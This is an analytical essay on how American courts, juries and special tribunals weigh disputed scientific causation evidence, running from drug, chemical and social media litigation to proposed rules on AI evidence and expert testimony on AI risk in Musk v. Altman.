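Borel sued before the United States had a national workplace limit for asbestos, which came in the early 1970s. But doctors had described the hazard decades earlier, and Britain had begun regulating it in 1931, so the courts did not discover it. The suits did expose what companies had known. In 1977 lawyers obtained letters from the 1930s in which executives discussed keeping research on asbestos out of the press. Earlier litigation had helped to hide the danger. In 1933 the manufacturer Johns-Manville settled eleven workers' suits on condition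 that their lawyer bring no more.

Courts also made it harder for regulators to act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in 1991, finding that the agency had not properly weighed less burdensome options. The EPA banned chrysotile, the last form in use, in 2024.

Lawsuits over a real hazard can also include false claims. Joseph Gitlin and colleagues (2004) had independent readers re-examine 492 chest X-rays from asbestos suits. The readers used by plaintiffs' lawyers had found possible asbestos damage in 96% of them, while the independent readers found it in 4.5%.

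PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, is a clearer case of lawyers getting ahead of regulators. In 1999 a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying sued DuPont, which dumped waste near his land. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, found documents about PFOA, which was then unregulated, and alerted the EPA. In a later class action, residents and DuPont agreed to let three epidemiologists decide whether PFOA could cause disease. About 69,000 people gave blood samples and medical histories. By 2012 the panel had found a probable link to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had promised not to dispute that PFOA could cause any disease the panel linked to it, and residents had promised to drop claims about other diseases, so juries had to decide only whether PFOA had harmed a particular person. DuPont and its spin-off Chemours settled the roughly 3,500 remaining suits for $671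 million in 2017, seven years before the EPA set a national limit for PFOA in drinking water.

### Zantac and Tylenol

PFOA claimants waited about seven years for the panel to finish. Most litigants will not wait that long, so the judge must rule on the evidence available. Litigation over the heartburn drug Zantac shows how much that ruling can depend on the judge. The drug's active ingredient, ranitidine, can break down into NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, and in 2020 the FDA asked manufacturers to take it off the market.

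In December 2022 Robin Rosenberg, the Florida judge overseeing the federal suits, excluded the experts who said that ranitidine (Zantac) caused cancer, and the plaintiffs lost without a trial. Nearly 75,000 people were soon pursuing the same claim in Delaware. Almost 80% of them had first registered in the federal litigation, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Trial Court Decision on Zantac Expert Testimony*. In May 2024 the Delaware judge, Vivian Medinilla, admitted the same categories of expert opinion. She applied a rule much like the federal one "with a liberal thrust favoring admission", in her words as quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm that defends companies.

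In July 2025, Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously reversed a trial judge's decision to admit expert testimony linking Zantac (ranitidine) to cancer, as Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Court Sides With Zantac Makers on Cancer Claims* (2025) reports. The justices held that she should not have presumed the testimony admissible. They also held that experts must give an opinion on the product itself, not just one component, according to Marshall Dennehey's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Reversal of Trial Court Decision on Zantac Expert Testimony* (2025). This mattered because much of the evidence concerned exposure to NDMA in other settings, such as rubber factories, and not people who had taken ranitidine.

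Research on people who had taken ranitidine mostly favoured the manufacturers. In 2023 Seng Chan You and colleagues compared about 1.2 million users of ranitidine and similar heartburn drugs in several countries and found no higher risk of cancer with ranitidine. The first jury to reach a verdict, in Chicago in May 2024, also found for the companies. Given this research, Rosenberg and the Chicago jurors were probably closer to the truth than Medinilla.

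The reversal came too late for one defendant, GSK, which had agreed in October 2024, while the appeal was pending, to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle about 80,000 claims. A company that fears a mistaken ruling may pay before a higher court can correct it. Some claims also continued after the Delaware decision. O'Brien (2026), in *Phila. judge declares recusal issue over in Zantac cases*, describes suits still pending in Philadelphia in November 2026.

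Appeal judges sometimes allow expert evidence that a trial judge has excluded. In 2023 a New York federal judge excluded experts who linked the painkiller Tylenol, taken in pregnancy, to autism and attention deficit disorder. In 2024 Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues published a study of almost 2.5 million Swedish children, which found a slightly higher risk after exposure that disappeared when they compared siblings. The Second Circuit ruled in 2026 that the judge was wrong to exclude the experts, but cautioned that its decision was neither political nor scientific, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Says Tylenol Maker Must Face Autism, ADHD Suits*. It later refused to reconsider. If the sibling comparison is sound, the trial judge was closer to the science, but the appeal judges were deciding only whether the experts' methods were good enough for a jury to hear their evidence.

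### Roundup

Scientists have not settled whether Roundup causes cancer, the question at issue in the litigation over it. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, the weedkiller's active ingredient, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The EPA and European regulators concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. They disagree partly because the cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some exposure, while regulators ask whether it does so in realistic use. They also weighed different studies, and regulators gave more weight to manufacturers' unpublished tests. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit threw out the EPA's conclusion on cancer, ruling that it was inadequately supported.

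Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues (2018) followed about 54,000 licensed pesticide users and found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer in the lawsuits. Luoping Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled that study with five others, focusing on the most heavily exposed people, and found a relative risk of 1.41. The table applies the formula from the Bendectin cases to the studies described so far.

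| Exposure and illness | Relative risk | Share of cases among exposed people due to the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Bendectin, birth defects | 0.95 | None (at most 4%) |
| Silicone implants, connective tissue disease | 1.24 | 19% |
| Heavy glyphosate use, non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 1.41 | 29% |
| Asbestos insulation work, cancer of the lung or its lining | 6.8 | 85% |

At a relative risk of 1.41, glyphosate caused fewer than a third of the cancers among heavy users, so a juror who relied on that average alone would always find for Monsanto. Some individual studies favour the plaintiffs more. In one of the studies Zhang pooled, Helen McDuffie and colleagues (2001) found a relative risk of about 2.1 among Canadian men who used glyphosate more than two days a year, which is just enough to meet the civil standard. But they compared men who already had the cancer with men who did not, and relied on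 what the men remembered using. In Andreotti's study, participants reported their use before the cancers were diagnosed. A juror could also reasonably find for a plaintiff who had much greater exposure than the people studied, or who had no other risk factor.

Juries have reached very different verdicts in lawsuits claiming that Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup causes cancer. In 2018 a San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper, and in 2019 an Oakland jury awarded a couple more than $2 billion. Judges cut these awards to about $20 million and $87 million. Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, then won nine trials in a row, but juries in Philadelphia and Georgia awarded more than $2 billion each in 2024 and 2025. The research did not change nearly enough to explain these swings. Differences between the plaintiffs explain some of them, and what jurors heard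 about the company probably explains others. Internal emails suggested that Monsanto employees had helped to write a reassuring scientific review published in 2000 under other people's names. The journal retracted it in 2025.

The Supreme Court took much of the dispute over Roundup away from juries without ruling on whether glyphosate is safe. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell more than $1 million because Roundup carried no cancer warning. In *Monsanto v. Durnell* (June 2026), the justices ruled seven to two that federal pesticide law bars such claims when the EPA has approved a label without the warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). This makes the EPA's judgement on warnings final, so if the agency is wrong, juries can no longer compensate for its mistake by punishing a missing warning. AI developers have no similar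 defence at present, because no federal agency approves the warnings on their models.

### Social media

The social media trials most resemble those that AI developers face, because the alleged defect is in software and the alleged injury is psychological. In thousands of suits, plaintiffs accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of designing their platforms to addict children. The research was already disputed before the first trial. In 2023, a National Academies committee concluded that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, although it accepted that some young people may be harmed.

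Carolyn Kuhl, the Los Angeles judge in charge of the California suits, admitted all but one of the plaintiffs' eleven experts on causation but barred them from discussing the companies' intentions. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), she explained that a California judge may exclude an opinion that is speculative or has no reasonable basis but may not resolve scientific controversies. She relied on a 2024 case about diesel fumes and lymphoma, in which appeal judges reasoned that the first victims of a new hazard should not be denied a trial because the research is unfinished. The same reasoning could help people who sue AI developers in California's state courts.

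The companies had a stronger objection than that the research was unfinished. They argued that the experts, and the studies they relied on, had not separated the harm caused by features such as infinite scroll and autoplay from the harm caused by users' posts. Jurors had to consider the two separately because Section 230, a federal law, protects the companies from liability for what users post. Kuhl thought this objection was too general to justify excluding all the experts, but jurors still faced a question that most researchers had not tried to answer.

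The first plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known as K.G.M., started using YouTube at six. *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff's Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a dispute over whether social media addiction is an illness, since the standard American manual of mental disorders does not list it. The psychiatrist Anna Lembke testified that about 40% of patients at Stanford's adolescent recovery clinic now came in with social media addiction. That figure reflects demand for treatment and does not establish what caused the patients' problems. Another psychiatrist, Kara Bagot, was the only professional who had diagnosed K.G.M. with the addiction. One of K.G.M.'s former therapists blamed a mix of factors including family conflict, the pandemic, bullying and social media. The defence's psychiatrist testified that K.G.M. had used the platforms to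 cope and would probably have had the same problems without them. K.G.M.'s lawyer attacked the psychiatrist's qualifications and her fee of $1,000 an hour, according to Daily Journal's *Defense expert says plaintiff used social media as coping tool* (2026).

In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jurors found both companies negligent. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta. K.G.M. had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that social media was the sole cause (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). The verdict is therefore compatible with the National Academies' conclusion, since a product can harm some children without changing the average.

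Two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed. California requires only nine votes, but federal juries normally have to be unanimous, so the same split there would have produced no verdict. The jurors also saw documents in which Meta discussed attracting children below its minimum age of 13, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Such documents are good evidence of what a company knew but very weak evidence of what made one girl depressed. Nobody has published a record of how the jurors used them.

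A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. That jury had an easier factual task because it could compare Meta's public statements with what the company knew, and did not have to trace one person's depression to one app. In August a judge, sitting without the jury, added $567 million and ordered measures to protect young users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The $25 billion penalty against Meta in the same state in October came from a separate privacy case.

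Kuhl refused in June to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta and YouTube have appealed. No other individual suit in the California litigation has reached a verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with two more teenagers, but Meta settled with the last of them during the trial's first days, and Snap settled with both on 2 November. Meta had already agreed in August to pay 47 states $17 billion and to strengthen its protections for children. The Los Angeles verdict, and the prospect of more like it, may therefore have influenced payments thousands of times its size before any appeal court had reviewed it.

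### Who was wrong and what corrected them

| Dispute | What courts did | What scientists concluded | What corrected the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bendectin | Some juries found for families | No detectable effect on birth defects | Trial and appeal judges, over about 15 years |
| Breast implants | Early juries found for women; companies settled | No link to connective tissue disease; frequent local injuries | Large studies, then two expert reviews |
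| Asbestos | Juries found for workers | A severe hazard | No correction needed on the hazard; many individual diagnoses were doubtful |
| PFOA | The parties let a panel decide what it can cause | Probable links to six conditions | The panel's findings bound both sides |
| Zantac | One judge excluded the experts, another admitted them | Little sign of higher cancer risk | Delaware's Supreme Court |
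| Roundup | Verdicts from nothing to over $2 billion | Still disputed | Judges cut awards; the Supreme Court barred many warning claims |
| Social media | Juries found for K.G.M. and New Mexico | Still disputed | Appeals pending |

Where scientists later reached a firm answer, the jury errors in this table all favoured plaintiffs, partly because errors against plaintiffs are harder to discover. A defendant who wrongly loses has the money to appeal and pay for more research, but when a judge wrongly excludes a plaintiff's expert, the suit ends and often the research does too, so the mistake may never be discovered. For example, the asbestos workers who settled in 1933 could easily have been remembered as people with weak claims.

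Jurors did worst on causation when a case had one sympathetic plaintiff, damaging company documents and no large studies. Early AI suits are likely to have all three. The Cincinnati jury, which heard only about causation, reached the same conclusion about Bendectin as scientists did. But jurors in such a trial don't hear what the company knew, which they appear to judge better than causation.

Later research may help less with AI than it did with drugs. Epidemiologists could keep studying Bendectin for decades because women had all taken much the same pill. A chatbot's developer may replace its model several times a year, so research on the version a plaintiff used could appear after the company has retired it. But a developer can keep every conversation, and it can randomly give some users a safer design and compare the results. That comparison would answer the causation question faster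 than any study of pregnant women could. Plaintiffs would need a court order, or an agreement like DuPont's, to see the results or to make a developer run the comparison.

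## Tests of procedures meant to help judges and juries with expert evidence

The PFOA panel could settle the scientific question because both sides had agreed in advance to accept its answer. Few litigants will agree to that, so judges and legislators have tried other ways to help judges and juries with expert evidence. Researchers have tested a few of these procedures in randomized experiments. For most of the others, the evidence is the opinions of judges and lawyers after the procedures were used, and some have never been used.

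### Notes, questions and discussion during the trial

American judges long discouraged jurors from taking notes or questioning witnesses. They feared that note-takers would miss testimony and dominate the deliberations, and that jurors who asked questions would start to take sides. Heuer and Penrod tested both practices in real trials, first in 67 Wisconsin trials and again in the 160 trials that also supplied their figures on judge-jury agreement, which they described in *Trial Complexity* (1994). They assigned each trial at random to allow notes, questions, both or neither, and gave the participants questionnaires afterwards. In *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* (1996), they reported no harmful consequences from either practice.

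Jurors asked an average of 2.3 to 5.1 questions per trial, less than one an hour, according to The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants. Those who could ask questions felt better informed and thought the questioning was more thorough, but that does not mean they reached better verdicts.

Mock trials are more informative here. Mock jurors who take notes usually remember more. In a mock trial over toxic injuries, Lynne ForsterLee and Irwin Horowitz found that note-takers were also better at telling more deserving plaintiffs from less deserving ones. But notes do little to protect jurors from other jurors' mistakes. In another experiment, 124 people watched a murder trial and then read a transcript of a deliberation. For some of them, the transcript contained six false statements favouring the prosecution. The people who most often remembered these statements as testimony were the most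 likely to convict, and taking notes did not prevent this.

Arizona lets civil jurors discuss the evidence before deliberations. According to *Speaking Rights*, supporters of this reform expected jurors to test their first impressions against what the others knew, and to have fewer forbidden conversations with each other and their families. Diamond and colleagues filmed trials in which the court had randomly assigned juries to discuss the evidence early or wait. They found no sign that early discussion committed jurors to the plaintiff, whose witnesses testify first. But the comparison is weak because few juries were told to wait, and most of those discussed the evidence early anyway.

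Federal judges can already let jurors ask questions, though few do. The new edition of the Benchbook, a manual for federal trial judges, is to include safeguards for such questions, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Questions may be more useful than notes in an AI trial, since a juror could ask something neither lawyer had thought to ask, such as whether a developer had trained a model on the test used to assess its safety.

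### Instructions on weighing evidence

Judges routinely tell jurors to consider an expert's qualifications, reasons and methods. Instructions can be more detailed where scientists know what makes a kind of evidence reliable, and eyewitness identification is the best-studied example. In 2012 New Jersey introduced instructions explaining how poor lighting, stress and badly run police line-ups can lead witnesses to identify the wrong person.

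Athan Papailiou, David Yokum and Christopher Robertson (2015) tested these instructions on mock jurors, some of whom saw a strong identification and others a weak one. The instructions made jurors more sceptical and less likely to convict in both cases, but no better at telling strong identifications from weak ones.

A warning to treat AI experts' forecasts with caution might have the same effect, which would hurt the side with the burden of proof. It would also be harder to write, because researchers know much less about which AI risk forecasts are reliable than about which eyewitnesses are.

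### Experts whom the court appoints

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert, whom both sides may cross-examine. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares the judge sets. For *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), a Federal Judicial Center study, Cecil and Willging surveyed every active federal trial judge. Of the 431 who replied, 86 (20%) had appointed an expert under the rule, just over half of them only once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered a question about the rule's usefulness thought such experts could help in some types of case, most often patent cases.

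Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Judges could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| The parties should present the evidence | 39 |
| Neutral experts are hard to find | 14 |
| It is hard to get the expert paid | 14 |
| Judges learn too late that they need one | 13 |
| Judges do not know the procedure | 11 |

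The practical obstacles are worse in jury trials, because a judge sitting alone can adjourn for weeks while an expert works, but jurors can't easily be kept waiting. All but one of the judges who appointed an expert just before or during a trial were sitting without a jury.

One judge used the rule to obtain evidence that neither side had. Eminent experts disagreed sharply about whether a planned school for disabled children stood on an earthquake fault. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved their case, but the defendants had denied them access to testing that might have proved it. After the trial he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge refused to stop construction. A judge in an AI case could likewise appoint an expert if a developer had kept the plaintiff's experts away from its model.

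Judges and jurors usually agree with a court-appointed expert. Of 58 judges who described the outcome, 51 said it was consistent with the expert's advice, and two said it was not. Carl Rubin, the judge in the Cincinnati Bendectin trial, also appointed experts in asbestos suits, and reported that juries agreed with them in 13 of 16 cases about whether the plaintiff had an asbestos disease. The drafters' notes to *Rule 706* mention the objection that such experts acquire an "aura of infallibility".

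Jurors' agreement with a court-appointed expert does not by itself show that they defer too much, because they might have reached the same verdict without the expert. Judges also tend to appoint experts when the parties' evidence is missing or evenly balanced, so an additional credible opinion will naturally decide the issue. In a mock-jury experiment by Nancy Brekke and colleagues (1991), jurors gave a court-appointed expert no more weight than one hired by a party.

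If real jurors do simply follow the appointed expert, their verdicts will be as accurate as the expert. Following an expert who is right 80% of the time would be much better than choosing correctly between rival experts 60% of the time, but jurors would have no way of noticing when the expert was wrong. If three experts on a panel are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. Sam Pointer's panel on breast implants had four members, though it took about two years to report.

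AI specialists would be hard to recruit as neutral experts. Many have worked for a leading developer or own shares in one, and others have campaigned against these companies. One judge in the survey said about experts in general that "in most fields, there is no neutral."

Economists may be easier to find. Judge Richard Posner appointed one to assess patent damages, and Sidak's *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* draws on that experience to recommend that other judges do the same.

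The power to appoint an expert can affect a case even when a judge does not use it. About a third of the judges who had made one appointment told Cecil and Willging that they had also threatened to appoint experts to encourage settlement. Some had seen the parties' experts moderate their positions in response.

### Experts who testify together

In an ordinary trial, jurors may hear the two sides' experts days apart, each answering a lawyer's questions. Australian courts and tribunals developed an alternative called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet without the lawyers and write down where they agree and disagree. They then testify side by side, and the judge takes them through the disagreements one at a time. The experts can question each other before the lawyers question them.

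Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated the method in 2005, and its members mostly thought that it made the evidence clearer and easier to compare. England began a pilot in Manchester in 2010 and added the method to its civil procedure in 2013. The legal scholar Hazel Genn evaluated the pilot, and her interim findings were favourable but came from few cases. Both evaluations relied mainly on participants' opinions, so they are good evidence that judges like the method but only weakly support the claim that it makes them more accurate.

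A more confident expert might also dominate the discussion, and a judge who does not follow the science may not notice. Civil juries are rare in Australia and England, so there is little experience of how jurors respond to the method. It would suit an injunction case against an AI developer, which a judge decides alone. In a jury trial, the experts' written list of agreed points could still help by showing jurors which parts of the testimony they did not need to resolve.

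### Tutorials, advisers and special masters

Judges can also ask the parties to teach them the subject before they rule, as is common in patent cases. In 2018 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, held a tutorial on climate change in a suit by two Californian cities against oil companies. He asked both sides questions such as what caused the ice ages. Chevron's lawyer accepted the mainstream scientific conclusion that human activity was the main cause of recent warming, which removed much of the expected dispute. Alsup accepted the science too, but dismissed the suit because he held that the problem belonged to Congress and the president. An appeal court later set his ruling aside on jurisdictional grounds. The tutorial clarified the facts, but Alsup decided the case on the limits of courts' powers, and a judge could do the same in a suit to halt AI development.

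A technical adviser explains the subject to the judge in private and does not testify. This is quick, but the parties cannot cross-examine the adviser or correct mistakes in advice they do not hear. Some judges told Cecil and Willging that, for this reason, they preferred to appoint experts under Rule 706.

Under Rule 53 of the federal civil rules, a judge can appoint a special master to supervise discovery, hear evidence or recommend findings, within limits. In 1997 the judge in an antitrust case against Microsoft appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig, but the appeals court removed him, partly because the judge had handed over the central issues. The legal basis for using masters and technical committees is stronger after a judgment. Microsoft's later settlement with the government set up a committee of three experts to monitor the company's compliance. Researchers have not run experiments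 comparing these arrangements with ordinary trials.

### The vaccine court

Congress created a specialist tribunal for vaccine injuries in 1986, when lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine were driving manufacturers out of the market. Officials of the Court of Federal Claims, called special masters, decide the cases without a jury. They are lawyers, but they hear vaccine claims full time. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, and claimants do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. If an injury is listed in an official table and began within a set time after the vaccination, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. Other claimants must prove causation, although a 2005 appeal decision, *Althen*, lets them prove it without epidemiological studies.

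More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had given their children autism. The special masters heard three test cases on each of two theories. One theory blamed the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine together with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative used in other vaccines, and the other blamed thimerosal alone.

In the first hearing, in 2007, the family of Michelle Cedillo relied on a laboratory that had reported measles virus in her intestine. Stephen Bustin, a molecular biologist testifying for the government, had examined the laboratory's records. The measles virus carries its genes as RNA, so the test had to copy RNA into DNA before it could detect the virus. The laboratory had sometimes obtained positive results after omitting that step, so those results must have come from stray DNA, which could not have come from the virus.

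The special master accepted this and rejected the claim in 2009, and by March 2010 all six test cases had failed. These rulings agree with the epidemiological research on vaccines and autism. The test cases show that a specialist without scientific training can follow a highly technical argument, at least when one side has able experts. The families also received consistent answers, unlike the Bendectin families, whose juries had contradicted one another.

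The vaccine tribunal was slower than Congress intended. The autism proceeding began in 2002 and took about eight years to reach its last test rulings. Congress's auditors found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years, against a legal target of 240 days. Claimants complain that the government contests cases as hard as a company would, in a system that Congress intended to be generous. They also object to the $250,000 limit on compensation for pain and suffering, which Congress set in 1986. A claimant who rejects the tribunal's decision may sue in an ordinary court, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the law bars claims over a vaccine's design.

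The tribunal also depends on politicians, because the health secretary can change the table. In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long argued that vaccines cause autism, called the programme broken and promised to fix it. A similar fund for people harmed by chatbots would need its own table, and researchers do not yet know enough about which injuries chatbots cause to write one.

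### Arthur Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist and engineer, proposed a different institution, for public policy rather than lawsuits, that would answer only factual questions. Scientists on each side of a controversy would present their case and cross-examine their opponents before a panel of judges. The judges would be respected scientists from neighbouring fields, close enough to understand the evidence but with no stake in the answer. They would publish what they thought was known and how uncertain it was, and elected officials would decide what to do.

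A presidential advisory group recommended an experiment with a science court in 1976, but the government never ran one. Critics doubted that anyone could cleanly separate facts from values, since whoever chooses the questions influences the policy. A dispute over a power line in Minnesota gave some support to this objection. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court to farmers who opposed the line. The farmers wanted the court to consider whether the state needed the line, as well as its effects on health, and the two sides never agreed on terms.

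Part of the frontier AI dispute would fit Kantrowitz's design. Scientists could argue before a panel about whether a particular model gives an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon, and could test the claim. Whether a given chance of disaster is acceptable would remain a political question.

### Proposals for AI evidence and AI disputes

The most advanced American proposal on AI evidence is Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which would regulate the use of AI output as evidence. An expert who relies on an AI tool already has to satisfy Rule 702. But the existing rules do not clearly cover a technician who runs a facial recognition system and reports the answer without knowing how the system works. They also do not clearly cover someone suing over a chatbot's advice who asks a second chatbot whether the advice was dangerous and offers its reply as evidence.

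The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish proposed Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft applied the tests in Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Two groups that often disagree about lawsuits criticised it. The American Association for Justice, an association of trial lawyers, doubted in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) that judges would apply the rule consistently. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours business, argued that it would encourage unreliable evidence.

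In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules took no action on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 but rewrote it for further study. The new draft covers only AI and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. Public comments had suggested unbiased validation tests (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The party offering the evidence would also have to give notice. At that point the rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

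By late 2026 the rule looked even less likely to be adopted. The committee's October symposium was to consider whether it was necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, describes the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to rely instead on hearsay law, which restricts testimony about what someone said outside court.

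The committee is also considering a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, or convincing fabrications made with AI. Anyone challenging an item as a deepfake would first have to offer evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. In a January 2026 survey described in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), only 15 of 931 federal judges had seen a party challenge a photograph or recording as a deepfake. That figure cannot include fakes that nobody noticed. Ontario is drafting rules on both problems, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

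Neither federal draft would help a jury choose between two human experts who disagree about whether a model is safe. A few other schemes come closer. In 2024 JAMS, an American private arbitration company, issued rules for AI disputes under which experts inspect a developer's system in a secure setting. This could solve the problem of access to trade secrets, but only for parties who agree to arbitrate, and usually out of public view. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let independent expert organisations certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from injury suits, but it did not pass that year.

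Dubai's international financial centre opened a specialist court for digital economy disputes, including those about AI, in 2021, and China has had internet courts since 2017. These courts mostly hear commercial, copyright and online disputes, so their record would provide little evidence of how specialist judges would handle a claim that a frontier model is too dangerous to build.

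## Musk v. Altman: a jury trial about OpenAI's purpose

The first jury trial about how a frontier AI developer governs itself took place in federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. It concerned OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI safely for the good of humanity. Musk gave it $38 million. He left in 2018, after the founders failed to agree on a new structure, and OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019. By the time of the trial, OpenAI, run by Altman, was one of the world's most valuable start-ups, and Musk had founded a competitor, xAI.

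Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use property for a particular public purpose, and that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached it by building a business. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that they had kept gains they should in fairness give up, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach by investing $10 billion in 2023. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

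OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's gifts were not specific enough to create a trust, and that the nonprofit still held a stake worth about $200 billion in the company, as Law360 reports. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of the company and stopped funding it when they refused.

### How 26 claims became three

Musk originally made 26 claims, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). In 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied his request for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she wrote that the founders' emails were "highly suggestive" but that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up". She put a few of the claims on a faster track to trial because the public had an interest in the answer.

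In January 2026 the judge refused to end the case against OpenAI by summary judgment. The only claim she let go forward against Microsoft was for aiding the breach of trust, as MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reports.

On 7 April, Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the conversion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms*, 2026). OpenAI objected that he had abandoned the only remedy he had been pursuing and that both sides would have to redo much of their preparation. Musk also dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial began on 27 April (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026).

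Musk was now asking for the return of gains and for changes to the company. These are equitable remedies, so Gonzalez Rogers could have decided the case alone, but she used an advisory jury of nine. Shari Diamond, who led the filming of juries in Arizona, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that judges rarely use advisory juries, but that a jury can make the outcome seem more legitimate. Judge Gibbons had defended juries on similar grounds in the Japanese television case.

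### Stuart Russell's opinions on AI risk

On 25 March 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on what the experts could say. Musk wanted jurors to hear from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. Russell offered four opinions, one of them about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

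| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial | Admitted |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider disruption | Irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks | Based only on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
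| The risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

Russell had not examined OpenAI's safety practices, but the judge thought his general opinions could help jurors decide whether the company had broken its commitments by pursuing profit, since Musk's case depended on the idea that AI was too dangerous to develop for money. She also did not think it unfair to OpenAI to let jurors hear about these dangers, because Musk had started his own for-profit AI company. She accepted Russell's long experience and the evidence he cited of enormous private investment as support for his opinions on companies' incentives.

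The judge gave two reasons for excluding Russell's opinion on catastrophe. First, Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed at a hearing that Russell did not adopt them as his own. An expert may draw on other people's work, but may not simply pass on hearsay from people whom the other side cannot question. Second, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, and she thought it did to the extent that the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities.

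Neither reason depends on whether the risk is real. An expert who could defend their own probability estimate would avoid the hearsay problem, although a judge might then find the method unreliable. The balance under Rule 403 also depends on the case. The probability of extinction has little to do with whether OpenAI kept a promise to a donor, but it would be central to a suit asking a judge to stop development. A judge would normally decide such a suit alone, so there would be no jury to prejudice. The ruling is therefore a weak guide to how courts would treat forecasts of catastrophe when the parties are arguing about the forecast itself.

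Gonzalez Rogers would not allow the word "extinction" at the trial, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. She did not want a debate about AI's dangers, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. But Musk raised the subject, testifying that artificial general intelligence must be developed safely. His case was that its risks made a nonprofit the best place to build it.

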